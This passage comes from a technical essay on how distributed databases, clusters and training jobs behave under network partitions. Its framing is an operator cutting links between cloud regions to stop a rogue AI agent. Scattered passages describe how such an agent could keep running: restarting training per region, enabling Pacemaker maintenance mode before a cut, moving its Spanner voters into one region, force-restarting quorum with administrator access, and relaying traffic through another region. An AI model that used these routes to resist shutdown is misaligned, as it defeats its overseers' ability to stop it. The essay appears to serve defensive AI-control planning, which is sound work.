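In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a failure every 18 minutes when Meta trains a model on 100,000 GPUs. In ordinary synchronous training, one failure makes the whole job restart from its last checkpoint. In the simplest restart procedure, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests a new set. If the scheduler had lost its quorum, the job might never get them back.

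Smaller jobs could last much longer. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 200 servers would have one interruption about every 52 hours. Meta also keeps spare GPUs ready to replace broken ones. If the agent had five spare servers and every interruption used one up, it would first lack a replacement at the sixth failure, after about 13 days.

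Losing the checkpoint store would do no immediate damage if the software could continue without saving. But after the next crash, the job would restart from the last checkpoint saved before the cut and lose all training since then.

Salpekar and colleagues' new method makes training less dependent on both services. They divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. A recovering group can copy the current state directly from GPUs in the healthy groups instead of fetching it from storage. The method cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. If the scheduler froze, such a job would probably shrink one group at a time instead of stopping at the first failure.

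### Training across regions

A cut most affects jobs that train one model across several regions. Such jobs are becoming more common as training outgrows single data centres, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026). Their machines may have to exchange hundreds of megabytes every few seconds, and the usual way of exchanging gradients directly between machines is highly sensitive to variations in delay, as *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes.

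If the copies exchange gradients at every step, cutting the links stalls training almost at once. A normal step in Meta's largest job takes about 20 seconds, so every GPU would be waiting for data from another region within that time. The standard exchange needs every participant, not just a quorum, so isolating one region would stall all three.

How long a training job can run after the cut depends on how it divides the work. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" splits the model itself between sites, according to *PowerScale* (2026). No site in such a design could continue training alone, because none would have the whole model. In *PowerScale*'s own design, each site trains a full copy on its own data, and the sites periodically combine their results. If they combined results every 100 steps and each step took 20 seconds, a site could train for up to 33 minutes after a cut before it had to wait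 for the others.

When a training job stalls, its machines are still on and each region may have a recent checkpoint. The agent could restart the job separately in each region with fewer machines. Training would be slower and would produce three different models, but an agent whose main goal was to improve itself might accept that.

Designers could avoid the stall by letting sites continue without waiting, but this can make the model worse. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports that one such method gave 11.7% worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after training on the same amount of data. The lower quality gives designers a reason to keep making sites wait, which preserves the operator's ability to stall the job.

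Google's researchers have since found a way to avoid most of that disruption. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies the CAP theorem to training, defining consistency as every processor having the same weights. Ordinary training preserves consistency by stopping whenever a part fails, while Decoupled DiLoCo gives it up so that training can continue.

The system divides the machines into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects parts of the model from the learners. Once a minimum number of learners, *K*, have reported, the syncer combines the parts and sends back the result without waiting for the rest. Google calls this minimum a quorum, but *K* doesn't have to be a majority. Because there is only one syncer, two sides can't each produce an official version.

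In simulations with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single synchronized group spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could drop broken parts and continue, while a setup with sixteen separate learners spent 86%. In Google's training experiments, models trained with separate learners performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. These tests simulated failing chips, so they are weaker evidence about a cut that separates whole regions for hours.

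Suppose the agent trains a model this way, with one learner in each region, the syncer in Virginia and *K* set to two. After a three-way cut, the syncer can reach only the learner in Virginia, so the shared model stops improving. If *K* were one, the shared model would keep improving, but with Virginia's data alone. In both cases, all three learners keep training their own copies. When the links return, each learner replaces its weights with the syncer's, one part at a time, and may lose much of what it learned alone.

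The published algorithm also has no limit on how long an isolated learner can run. A learner stops when the global step count reaches a target, and it gets that count from the syncer. A learner cut off in Ireland would never receive the final count, so it would keep training until its machines failed or someone shut them down.

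## How split-brain safeguards and recovery procedures respond to a deliberate cut

The isolated learner in Ireland keeps training because its software has no rule that switches a machine off when it loses contact with the other regions. Some cluster software has such a rule. Other software is designed to keep a service running by changing the list of voters or getting an extra vote from a third site.

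Engineers built split-brain safeguards and recovery procedures for accidents. When the operator isolates Ireland, the machines in Virginia stop getting replies, just as they would if a digger had cut the cable. The software can't distinguish a deliberate cut from an accidental one, so it treats both as faults. Whether its response helps the operator depends on settings that the customer probably chose with broken cables in mind.

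### Cutting the power to a silent machine

Refusing writes is enough to protect a database in which every write needs a vote, but not a disk that two machines can write to directly. A machine that is no longer in the cluster may still reach that disk, so clusters with shared disks use fencing, which Red Hat's *Fencing* defines as the ability to prevent a machine from running the cluster's programs even when it doesn't respond to commands.

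The usual way to fence a machine is to cut its power, which is known as STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". In fabric fencing, the machine stays on but loses access to something it needs, such as the shared disk or the network. A cut between regions is a crude form of fabric fencing, since a machine loses access to the other regions but keeps access to everything inside its own.

Suppose Pacemaker, an open-source cluster manager, runs a database for the agent. The cluster has one machine in each of three regions, and the database is active on the Irish one. The operator isolates Ireland. Virginia and Oregon have two of the three votes, so they are authorized to fence the Irish machine, and one of them sends a request to a device that controls that machine's power. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) lists several suitable devices, including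 remotely managed power strips.

But the fencing request has to reach Ireland, and the operator has just cut the links. The request fails unless the power device is on a separate management network that still works. By default, according to ClusterLabs' *Cluster-Wide Configuration*, Pacemaker allows 60 seconds for a fencing action and stops making immediate retries after ten failures. Red Hat warns that the cluster can't resume normal operation until fencing succeeds or the missing machine reboots and rejoins.

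Virginia and Oregon therefore have a quorum but leave the database off. In Ireland, Pacemaker has no quorum, so by default it shuts the database down there too. Isolating one region has stopped the database in all three, which wouldn't happen to a Raft group of the same size.

If the customer has turned fencing off, Pacemaker treats a machine that stops responding as running nothing and immediately starts the database elsewhere. Red Hat does not support clusters set up this way.

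In a cluster of two machines, if the link between them breaks but both can still reach the power devices, each may switch the other off. Red Hat advises customers to add a delay on one side so that only one machine goes down. An operator who cuts the link in such a cluster can expect one machine to keep working.

### Machines that reset themselves

A watchdog is a timer that resets a machine unless its software keeps restarting the countdown. It needs no network, so it still works when the operator has cut every link. Pacemaker clusters often combine it with a program called SBD, which exchanges messages through a shared disk or, in diskless mode, relies on the watchdog alone. According to SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD*, every machine needs a watchdog to make sure misbehaving machines stop.

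An older SUSE guide describes three machines in a network split that leaves A alone while B and C can still communicate. If most of the shared disks that SBD uses are also out of reach, A resets itself, and B and C keep running. If all three machines are cut off from one another, each is in A's position, so all three should reset.

Machines on the surviving side get no confirmation that A has gone down, so they wait for a fixed time and then assume it has, much as a lock service waits for a lease to run out. Red Hat recommends waiting twice the watchdog's timeout, or 20 seconds for a watchdog set to 10.

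Of these safeguards, a self-reset comes closest to what the operator wants. It ends every process and clears the memory, including any loaded model weights. However, the machine then restarts. Pacemaker should hold back the programs it manages until the cluster has a quorum, but an agent process outside Pacemaker's control could start with the operating system.

According to its *Support Policies for RHEL High Availability Clusters*, Red Hat supports this kind of fencing on cloud platforms that offer a suitable watchdog timer. But someone has to install it, so the agent's 200 rented machines wouldn't reset themselves unless the agent, or whoever prepared their software, had set it up.

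### Pacemaker's choices without a quorum

A customer can choose what Pacemaker does in any part of the cluster that has lost its quorum.

| Setting | What Pacemaker does in that part | Result of a three-way cut |
|---|---|---|
| stop (default) | Stops every program it manages | Everything stops in every region |
| demote | Turns active copies into standbys and stops everything else | No region has an active copy |
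| freeze | Manages what is already there but takes over nothing from unreachable machines | Running programs continue |
| ignore | Carries on as if it had a quorum | Running programs continue, and extra copies may start |
| fence | Fences every machine | Machines reset, if a working fencing method exists |

Pacemaker's default is much harsher than Kubernetes's, which leaves pods running when etcd freezes. If Pacemaker managed the agent's programs with default settings, cutting the regions apart would stop them. Microsoft's *Understanding cluster and pool quorum* describes a similar rule for Windows Server clusters, in which machines that can't confirm a majority stop their cluster service and rejoin automatically when contact returns.

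At the other extreme, a customer might choose "ignore" and also turn fencing off. Each region would then operate as if the other two were running nothing, so a database with one active copy before the cut could end up with three.

Anyone who can edit the cluster's configuration can change the setting. Pacemaker also has a maintenance mode, in which it doesn't start or stop anything. An agent with administrator access could turn that mode on before a cut to keep the default rule from stopping its programs.

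### Tokens that block an outdated lock holder

Some systems leave an outdated program running but reject its writes. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the problem they address, which arises even with a perfect lock service. A program takes a lock and then pauses for so long that the lock expires. A second program takes the lock. The first then resumes as if it still had the lock and overwrites the second one's work.

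A fencing token is a number that the lock service increases every time it grants the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, the first program receives token 1 and pauses, and the second receives token 2. When the first program's late write arrives with token 1, the storage rejects it. The lock service can't enforce this alone, so the storage has to check the token on each request, according to etcd's demonstration of the technique.

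Suppose the agent's planner is in Ireland with token 7, and the operator isolates Ireland. A new planner in Virginia gets token 8, and any storage that has received a request with token 8 will reject the old planner. But storage in Ireland has received no token higher than 7 since the cut, so it still accepts the old planner's writes.

After a three-way cut, tokens don't help the operator. The lock service has lost its quorum and can't issue token 8, so token 7 remains the highest. The old planner can still write to any storage it can reach, because tokens only block a planner after a new one has taken over.

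### A vote from a third site

When a single cut can split a group in half, the standard remedy is to add one more vote at another location. Google Cloud's *Demystifying Cloud Spanner multi-region configurations* explains that Spanner uses witnesses for this purpose, because with replicas in only two regions, losing either region would leave no majority.

Microsoft's *Configure and manage quorum* advises customers with two main sites to put a witness in a third, so that both main sites have an equal chance of surviving. SUSE offers an arbitrator, a program outside the cluster that helps decide which side continues. A cluster with an arbitrator can survive more failures than the ordinary quorum rules allow, according to SUSE's *Configuring QDevice and QNetd in an Existing High Availability Cluster*.

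Suppose a Windows cluster has three machines in Virginia, three in Ireland, and a witness that holds a seventh vote, so a quorum is four. The operator cuts the link between the two regions, expecting a three-three split to stop both sides. Both regions can still reach the witness, and whichever gets its vote has four and keeps running.

Witnesses are easy to overlook because they can be tiny. One type is a shared folder on a file server, and another is a small file in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft recommends the cloud version for any cluster with internet access, so a cluster may reach its witness, which holds the deciding vote, over the public internet. That connection would stay open if a provider disconnected the private fibre between its own regions.

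Cutting off the witness too early can also backfire by leaving one region running. When a Windows cluster with an even number of machines loses its witness, it removes one machine's vote to make the total odd. Six machines, three in each region, then have five votes and a quorum of three. If the operator cuts the link between the regions an hour later, the region that still has three votes keeps running. If the operator had cut off the witness and the link together, each region would have had three of seven votes and both would have stopped.

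### Clusters that lower their own quorum

Microsoft calls this adjustment dynamic quorum, and it applies to machines as well as witnesses. When some machines disappear, the others check whether they still have a majority. If they do, the cluster recalculates the majority from the survivors alone. A cluster of four can shrink in this way to a single working machine, as long as the losses come one after another. (Clusters that use Microsoft's pooled-storage feature, Storage Spaces Direct, can lose only two machines, because the storage has a separate quorum that doesn't adjust.)

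Microsoft says that dynamic quorum can't keep a cluster running if it loses most of its votes at once. The remaining votes must be a majority of the old count before the cluster can adopt a new count.

Consul, a HashiCorp program that helps services find one another, removes failed servers from its list of Raft voters. According to HashiCorp's *Consul Autopilot*, this cleanup is on by default, and a removed server no longer counts towards the quorum. A customer can set a minimum number of voters, but the default is zero. Nomad, HashiCorp's scheduler for running programs across many machines, uses the same cleanup.

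Removing lost servers from the membership list can also prolong a freeze. In *Cluster unable to elect a leader after restarting a follower*, thomacr (2023) describes a test in which a three-server Consul cluster lost one follower and the leader removed it from the list. That left two voters, both of which had to agree. thomacr then stopped the leader and restarted the lost follower. Two of the original three servers were running, but the one still on the list rejected the restarted server's vote request because the restarted server was no longer a member, so the cluster could not elect a leader.

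A Consul maintainer replied that this was expected behaviour and recommended the minimum-voter setting. An operator who reconnects a region could likewise find that there is still no leader, even with enough machines back in contact.

Consul's servers may not feel a cut between regions at all. HashiCorp suggests spreading them over the zones of one region.

### Five regions, cut together or one at a time

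Automatic removal makes the timing of the cuts important. Suppose a Raft group has one voter in each of five regions: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Frankfurt. The operator wants to isolate Ireland, Oregon and Frankfurt, and the leader removes any voter that doesn't respond for five minutes.

If the operator isolates all three at once, Virginia and Ohio have two votes out of five and the group stops. They can't remove the missing voters, because changing the list also needs a quorum. The group survives if the operator waits for each removal before making the next cut.

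| Stage | Voters on the list | Quorum | Voters in contact | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three isolated at once | 5 | 3 | 2 | Stop |
| Ireland isolated | 5 | 3 | 4 | Continue |
| Leader removes Ireland | 4 | 3 | 4 | Continue |
| Oregon isolated | 4 | 3 | 3 | Continue |
| Leader removes Oregon | 3 | 2 | 3 | Continue |
| Frankfurt isolated | 3 | 2 | 2 | Continue |

Both sequences end with the same two regions in contact. They have two of five votes in the first and two of three in the second.

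Raft's rules would prevent the three isolated voters from forming a rival group even if the operator had left them connected to one another, although they are a majority of the original five. Ireland needs three votes from its list of five, but Oregon and Frankfurt would both refuse because their logs contain newer entries. Oregon also needs three votes, from its list of four, and Frankfurt would refuse because its log is newer. Frankfurt needs two votes from a list of itself, Virginia and Ohio, and can't reach either of the others.

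With this group, the operator has to make each cut less than five minutes after the one before it. Isolating the regions more gradually, to check the effect of each cut before making the next, would defeat the purpose.

### Databases that replace missing voters

Many databases copy a missing voter's data to another machine and give that machine the vote. The group keeps its original size, and its voters gradually move into the regions that are still connected. CockroachDB does this when a member of a Raft group stops responding, according to Cockroach Labs' *Replication layer*.

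Copying data uses a lot of resources, so these databases first wait in case the machine comes back. CockroachDB waits five minutes by default, according to a guide on Agent Zone. YugabyteDB waits 15 minutes, which Mull's *Fine-Grained Control for High Availability* describes as normally plenty for temporary faults and planned maintenance. TiKV, the storage layer of TiDB, waits 30 minutes, according to a user's answer in the PingCAP forum discussion *Will the lost replica of a region be automatically rebuilt*.

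OceanBase, a database that uses Paxos, stops sending requests to an unresponsive server after 10 seconds but waits an hour before changing the list of voters. It then removes the missing replicas and tries to rebuild them on other servers in the same zone. If the operator has isolated the whole zone, there may be nowhere to rebuild them, and the voting group would shrink.

| Database | Default wait | What happens next |
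|---|---|---|
| CockroachDB | 5 minutes | Replacement on another machine |
| YugabyteDB | 15 minutes | Replacement on another machine |
| TiKV | 30 minutes | Replacement on another machine |
| OceanBase | 1 hour | Removal, then replacement in the same zone if possible |

A database that replaces lost voters gives the operator less time than one that only removes them. Suppose the operator isolates Ireland, Oregon and Frankfurt at three-minute intervals, and the database acts five minutes after losing a region. A database that only removes voters drops Ireland at five minutes, leaving four on the list. When the operator isolates Frankfurt at six minutes, Virginia and Ohio have two of the four votes, one short of a majority.

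A database that replaces voters might instead put Ireland's replacement in Ohio at the five-minute mark, if it could copy the data almost instantly. Virginia and Ohio would then have three of the five votes after the last cut, so writes would continue. To be sure of stopping this group, the operator has to finish all three cuts within five minutes of the first.

A group can't always replace members that have been cut off. The surviving regions need spare machines, and the customer's rules about where data may be stored can forbid moving it there. Replacement also stops once the group has lost its quorum.

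Vendors also fix faults that would have made an incomplete cut more effective. In CockroachDB, one replica of each shard holds a lease to handle the shard's reads and writes. Before version 25.2, that replica kept the lease by updating a record stored elsewhere in the database. If a cut separated the replica from the shard's other replicas but not from that record, it kept the lease but couldn't write, and the shard could stay down until the cut ended. The lease now depends on support from a majority of the shard's replicas. In Cockroach Labs' tests, the database recovered from this kind of partition in less than 20 seconds.

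### Ethereum's inactivity leak

All the automatic changes described so far need a quorum's approval, so none can rescue a group that has already frozen. Ethereum, a public blockchain, has a rule that can rescue such a group. Its voters, called validators, each deposit money as a stake, and a block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the total stake approve it.

If validators holding more than a third of the stake go silent, no block can become final, although the remaining validators continue to add new ones. After a short wait, the protocol begins an inactivity leak, which reduces the silent validators' stakes slowly at first and then faster. The leak continues until the active validators hold two-thirds of the remaining stake.

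Let *a* be the active share of the stake before the outage, and let *x* be the fraction of their deposits that the silent validators have left. Blocks become final again when

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*) ≥ 2/3

If 60% of the stake is still active, the silent validators have to lose a quarter of their deposits. If only half is active, they have to lose half, which takes weeks.

Suppose a cut divides the validators into two equal halves and lasts for those weeks. On each side, the validators on the other side appear silent, so each side's ledger reduces the other's stakes. Eventually each side holds two-thirds of the stake on its own ledger and starts making blocks final again. The result is a split brain, with two ledgers that contradict each other. Without the leak, both sides would have safely remained unable to make blocks final.

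Windows and Consul avoid this because a majority has to approve each change to the count. The same rule keeps them frozen when no majority exists, until someone steps in. Ethereum's validators belong to many independent owners, and no administrator has the authority to restart them all, so the protocol has to recover by itself. An operator could rely on a cut to delay final decisions on such a network for hours or days, but not indefinitely.

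### Restarting a frozen group by hand

Most quorum losses end without anyone having to override the quorum requirement. Canonical's *How to recover a MicroCloud cluster*, written for a small private-cloud product, says that database operations resume when the missing members come back online. CockroachDB returns errors after 60 seconds instead of leaving requests to hang, and keeps checking in the background whether the affected data is available again.

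If the missing machines never return, someone has to choose between leaving the database frozen and restoring it with some data missing. Cockroach Labs' *Disaster Recovery Planning* covers a cluster in three regions that has permanently lost two of them. It advises the customer to restore the latest backup into a new cluster, which loses everything written since that backup. With daily backups, that could be almost 24 hours of writes.

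Other vendors let an administrator rebuild the group from the surviving replicas. Oracle's *Failover and Switchover Operations* says an administrator can reduce the quorum to the zones still available, and warns that data loss is possible. PingCAP calls its version for TiDB "unsafe recovery" and tells customers to check afterwards whether the database's indexes still match its data.

The risk comes from the same overlap that makes majority voting safe. If every committed write is on at least *q* of *n* voters, a set of *s* survivors is certain to include a copy only when

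*s* + *q* > *n*

In a group of five with a quorum of three, at least three members must survive to guarantee that together they hold every write the database has confirmed. But three survivors are already a quorum, so they don't need a recovery procedure.

The agent's task list might be replicated on machines A and B in Virginia, C and D in Ireland, and E in Oregon. Just before a cut separates the three regions, A commits a claim on task 43 with the help of B and E. An administrator in Ireland then forces C and D to act as a complete group. They have no record of the claim, so another machine can claim task 43. Forcing a restart in Virginia instead would have lost nothing, because A was the leader and had every committed entry. The administrator might be unable to tell from Ireland which choice was safe.

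Administrators on opposite sides of the cut can also each force-start the cluster. A force-started Windows cluster ignores its normal quorum settings and copies the chosen machine's configuration to every other machine it can reach. Microsoft tells administrators to start the remaining machines in a mode that lets them join the existing cluster but not form their own, since a second cluster might compete with the first. During a cut between regions, an administrator in Virginia can't impose that mode on machines in Ireland.

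#### Spanner's switch to one region

Google designed Spanner's dual-region databases so that an administrator can override the quorum without losing writes. Every commit needs at least two of the three voters in each region, so at most one voter in either region lacks a committed write. If one region takes over and needs two of its three voters to agree, at least one of those two must have the write. Google Cloud therefore promises no data loss from a regional outage or a partition.

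Google Cloud's monitoring shows the health of the two-region quorum and of each region separately. If each region is healthy but the joint quorum isn't, Google attributes the problem to a network partition and recommends switching to the region where the leader normally is. A deliberate cut between Sydney and Melbourne would produce this pattern. A customer who followed the guidance would undo the operator's freeze, usually within a minute of starting the switch.

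Google can also make the switch itself, but this may take up to 45 minutes from the first sign of failure because Google gathers further evidence that the whole region is down. A cut that leaves both regions healthy might not meet that test, in which case the database would stay frozen until someone acted.

Google Cloud's *Change dual-region quorum* warns that choosing a region that is down makes the database unavailable until that region returns. After a manual switch, the customer must also change the database back once the link works again.

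### Who can give the order

An operator who depends on a freeze needs to know who else can end it. Anyone whose account has a particular permission on a Spanner dual-region database can change its quorum, according to Google Cloud's technical reference page *Method*. Google's staff don't have to approve each change. If the rogue agent has taken over an account with that permission, it can change the quorum itself, as long as the account can still reach Google's control plane.

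An agent that expected a cut could also prepare for it. Google lets customers move a Spanner database from one layout to another without downtime, so the agent could move its task list from nam3, which has voters in three regions, to a layout with all three voters in one region. The operator's map of voters would then be out of date, and separating the regions would no longer stop writes.

On machines that a customer manages, administrator access usually includes the authority to override quorum. Changing the quorum settings of a Windows cluster requires administrator rights on every machine in it. Microsoft warns that after a forced start, the administrator is "in full control of the cluster", and the software no longer uses votes to decide whether the cluster may run.

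Quorum loss protects data when machines follow the same protocol but can't communicate. Its designers assumed that an administrator who overrode it would be trying to repair the service, so they provided override procedures and warned mainly about lost data. An agent that administers its own five voters can use the same procedures, and the risk of losing a few task claims would matter little compared with getting its list back. To make the freeze last, the operator has to take away the agent's administrator access as well as its network links.

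## What partition tests and real outages show

Even after removing the agent's administrator access, the operator still depends on the database software to stop when it should. Paxos and Raft have correctness proofs, but the programs that implement them have bugs. A bug might let a side without a quorum keep accepting writes, so the agent keeps claiming tasks. It might also destroy other customers' records.

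### Failures in the bug trackers

Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, examined 136 failures that partitions had caused in 25 widely used systems, including MongoDB, Cassandra, Elasticsearch and Kafka. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a consultancy that tests the safety of distributed systems. They found the other 32 by testing seven systems with NEAT, a tool they built. For the reported failures, they read the logs, the discussions between users and developers, and the code fixes. They reproduced 24 of these failures.

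| Finding | Share of the 136 failures |
|---|---|
| The system crashed or broke one of its guarantees | 80% |
| The system lost data | 27% |
| The user got no error or warning | 90% |
| The damage outlasted the partition | 21% |
| Isolating a single machine was enough | 88% |
| The failure needed two partitions | 1% |

The 80% figure is a share of the failures studied, so it doesn't show how often partitions end in disaster. Alquraan and colleagues counted each failure once, whether it hit one customer or thousands, and they had no count of the partitions that systems survived. There must be many, since earlier research they cite found that failed switches alone had partitioned Google's networks 40 times in two years. The sample also leans towards serious cases. The researchers dropped bug reports that developers had marked as minor, and left out any failure that an ordinary machine crash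 could also cause.

The study therefore doesn't show how often databases stop as designed, only how they go wrong. Leader election played a part in 40% of the 136 failures, and in more than half of those, about 31, two leaders were active at once. This doesn't harm the data in a correct Raft group, but isolated leaders in MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB still answered reads from their own copies. If the agent kept its task list in such a database, its machines on the isolated side could read an old version, though they couldn't claim any tasks.

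Some systems kept working on both sides. When NEAT split a cluster running Apache Ignite, an in-memory data store, the machines on each side treated the others as crashed. Each side removed the missing machines from its list and kept granting semaphores, which are counters that limit how many programs may use something at once. The researchers had chosen Ignite's most reliable settings. If the agent had relied on a semaphore to keep itself to one planner, a cut could have left it with two.

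RethinkDB failed in a subtler way. It uses Raft, except that a server deletes its log when an administrator removes it from the group. Suppose a group has servers 1 to 5, and a network fault stops servers 1 and 2 from reaching 4 and 5, while server 3 can reach everyone. An administrator then asks server 4 to shrink the group to two members. Server 4 removes servers 1, 2 and 3, and server 3 deletes its log, including the entry that removed it.

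Servers 1 and 2 never receive notice of the change, so they still count server 3 as a member, and it still answers them. Servers 4 and 5 are now a majority of the new group, while servers 1, 2 and 3 are a majority of the old one, and both groups control the same data. Majority voting is safe only if the server that two majorities share keeps a record of what it agreed to, and RethinkDB's change erased that record.

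### When a cut leaves a way around

The fault in the RethinkDB example is a partial partition, in which two groups of machines can't reach each other but a third group can reach both. An operator creates one by cutting the link between Virginia and Ireland but overlooking the links to Oregon. Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures that Alquraan and colleagues studied, and the same laboratory at the University of Waterloo later studied partial partitions separately.

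Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Generic Fault Tolerance Technique for Partial Network Partitioning*, studied failures caused by partial network partitions in 12 systems. Another version of their paper, *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, describes 51 failures taken from bug trackers, excluding minor ones. About 75% were catastrophic, and 84% gave the user no warning. All 51 could happen after a single machine lost contact with some of the others. A later extension by Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues (2022), *Partial Network Partitioning*, added one system and three failures, and the percentages hardly changed.

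Alfatafta and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 13 percentage points, assuming their reports are a random sample of the failures that happen in practice. The sample probably isn't random, because people report the failures they notice, and most of the reported failures gave no sign that anything was wrong.

When a cut leaves one network path open, the effects can be opposite in different products. In one test of Elasticsearch, a search engine that also stores data, Alquraan and colleagues cut the link between a primary server and one of its two replicas. The other replica could still reach both servers, but it voted for the cut-off replica anyway, so the cluster had two leaders and both accepted writes. After the link was repaired, Elasticsearch discarded all the writes that one of them had accepted.

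RabbitMQ, a messaging system, can do the reverse. One of its settings makes a server pause when it detects a partial partition. Alfatafta and colleagues ran a cluster of 15 servers and cut one off from 13 others, while the remaining server could still reach them all. In a typical run, 12 servers paused. A complete cut around the same server would have left the other 14 fully connected. VoltDB, a database, keeps only the largest set of servers that can all reach one another and shuts down the rest. If that set lacks any piece of the data, VoltDB shuts down entirely. The researchers calculate that isolating 10% of the servers would cause a total shutdown more than half the time.

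A healthy voting service doesn't prevent this. Many systems use ZooKeeper, a coordination service similar to etcd, to monitor their leader and replace it if it fails. If the leader loses contact with its followers but can still reach ZooKeeper, ZooKeeper detects no failure and doesn't replace the leader. The followers pause because they can't reach the leader. ActiveMQ and Kafka, two more messaging systems, both stopped in this way. Kafka's developers have since replaced ZooKeeper with their own version of Raft.

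If an incomplete cut stops a system like this, the path it left open is still there for the agent to use.

A partial partition can also make a workload do extra work. In the data-processing system MapReduce, a manager program that lost contact with one of its workers started a second worker on the same task. The original worker could still reach everything it needed, so both finished and returned results. Kubernetes might duplicate the agent's pods in the same way if only Ireland were isolated.

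Alfatafta and colleagues' remedy would make an operator's job harder. Their program, Nifty, runs on every machine in a cluster and regularly checks that machine's connection to each of the others. When two machines lose contact, Nifty relays their traffic through a machine that can still reach both. It hid partial partitions from all six systems they tested, with almost no loss of speed.

Nifty does not depend on the provider's routers to redirect traffic. If the agent's machines ran something similar, those in Virginia and Ireland could keep exchanging messages through a rented machine in Oregon unless the regions were completely separated. This would work even if the provider had configured its routers not to carry traffic between Virginia and Ireland by that route.

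### How Jepsen catches a wrong answer

Bug reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. Jepsen instead breaks the network on purpose and checks every answer the database gives. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, by Jepsen's founder, describes one such test in detail (Kingsbury, 2025).

Kingsbury ran clusters of three to six servers, with client programs that sent a random mixture of reads and writes. Meanwhile the test software cut network links, killed or froze processes, set clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds and damaged files on disk. The network cuts included clean splits and partial partitions. The software kept a record, called a history, of when each request began, when the reply arrived and what the reply contained.

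A checker then looks for an order of events that could explain every reply. If the database promises strong serializability, that order must also agree with real time. Strong serializability extends the CAP theorem's kind of consistency to whole transactions.

Suppose machine 12 claims task 42 and gets its confirmation at 10:00:01. Machine 150 starts reading the list at 10:00:02 and finds task 42 unclaimed. The claim must come before the read, because it finished before the read began. But the read must also come before the claim, because it didn't return the claim's result. The checker represents each operation as a point and each "must come before" as an arrow. These two arrows form a loop, so no order is possible and the database has violated its guarantee.

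Kingsbury ended each test by checking whether each timed-out write had taken effect, repeating the reads until the database returned a definite result.

A clean result means the checker found no violation in the runs it examined. It is little evidence that the service stayed up, since a database that refused every request would never give a wrong answer. This limitation matters less to an operator hoping the service will freeze than to a customer. If a minority side wrongly confirmed a write during a partition, the write would later be missing or contradict another, and the checker should find it.

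The checkers can have bugs too. In October 2026 Jepsen fixed one of its standard checks, which had a major safety bug caused by faults in a library of data structures. Kingsbury's model of TigerBeetle used the same library, though not the same check.

### A database that held and one that lost writes

TigerBeetle, a database for financial accounts, replicates its data with Viewstamped Replication, a consensus protocol that, like Raft, needs a majority. In an analysis the company paid for, Kingsbury found no violations of the strong serializability its developers promise from version 0.16.26 onward, under partitions alone or combined with crashes, wrong clocks and damaged disks. He found two safety bugs in earlier versions. Some searches left out results, and a debugging feature returned wrong timestamps. Neither bug required a partition, and the developers fixed both.

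When Kingsbury killed one server in a three-server TigerBeetle cluster, leaving a quorum of two, requests that had taken 1 to 50 milliseconds began taking around 100 seconds. The delays lasted almost 1,000 seconds, until he restarted the dead server. TigerBeetle passed each write from server to server around a ring, so one dead server delayed the servers after it. The developers had largely fixed this by version 0.16.43. An operator who isolated one region of an older cluster could easily have mistaken the delay for a freeze, even though the database was still committing writes.

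TigerBeetle's client software also keeps resending each request until it gets an answer, and the developers had not changed this by the end of the analysis. If the agent's task list were in TigerBeetle, the agent's machines would get no error that might crash a careless program. They would wait, then start claiming tasks again as soon as the regions reconnected.

MariaDB Galera Cluster, which replicates the MariaDB database so that every server can accept writes, did worse. *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, an unpaid analysis Jepsen published in March 2026, reports that the cluster occasionally lost committed transactions when processes crashed and the network split. The cluster's recommended settings also let a server confirm a write before saving it to disk, so several crashes in quick succession could destroy confirmed data. Even on a healthy network, one transaction could silently overwrite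 another's update.

Jepsen tested version 2.12.1 of the messaging system NATS and saw no data loss from simple partitions, pauses or process crashes, but damaged files could make the cluster lose data. The company behind NATS replied in December 2025 that version 2.12.3 fixed several problems with cluster membership changes and that it was still working on recovery from damaged files (Twigg (2025), in *Jepsen*).

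Twigg also explains that, by default, NATS saves outstanding messages to disk only every two minutes. An operator who cut the power to all of a cluster's servers at once could therefore destroy up to two minutes of messages that NATS had already confirmed. Cutting the network between the servers wouldn't destroy those messages, because they would still be in memory.

Several of Jepsen's older results concern software that has already come up as a possible home for the agent's records.

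| System and year | Result | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| YugabyteDB, 2019 | Lost confirmed writes in rare cases that involved several partitions | Yes |
| etcd, 2020 | Reads and writes of its records were correct, but two programs could hold the same lock | Locks can't be made fully safe; a bug that made them worse was fixed |
| Redis-Raft development builds, 2020 | 21 problems, including split brain and total data loss when a leader changed | All but one |

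The theory of leases predicts the etcd result. YugabyteDB's lost writes are more relevant to the operator's plan, because separating three regions creates several partitions at once.

These analyses aren't a random sample either. Vendors can hire Jepsen, and some do so before their product is finished. But a test of a named version shows whether that particular database gave a wrong answer when testers split its network, which the Waterloo studies can't show.

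### GitHub's 43 seconds

In October 2018, GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, had one of the best-documented partitions. It kept its records of users, discussions and proposed changes in MySQL databases. Each database had a primary in a data centre on the US East Coast, with copies there and on the West Coast.

A program called Orchestrator decided which server was the primary. Its nodes ran in the East Coast data centre, the West Coast data centre and a public cloud on the East Coast. They used Raft, so choosing a new primary required a majority vote, but writing to a primary did not.

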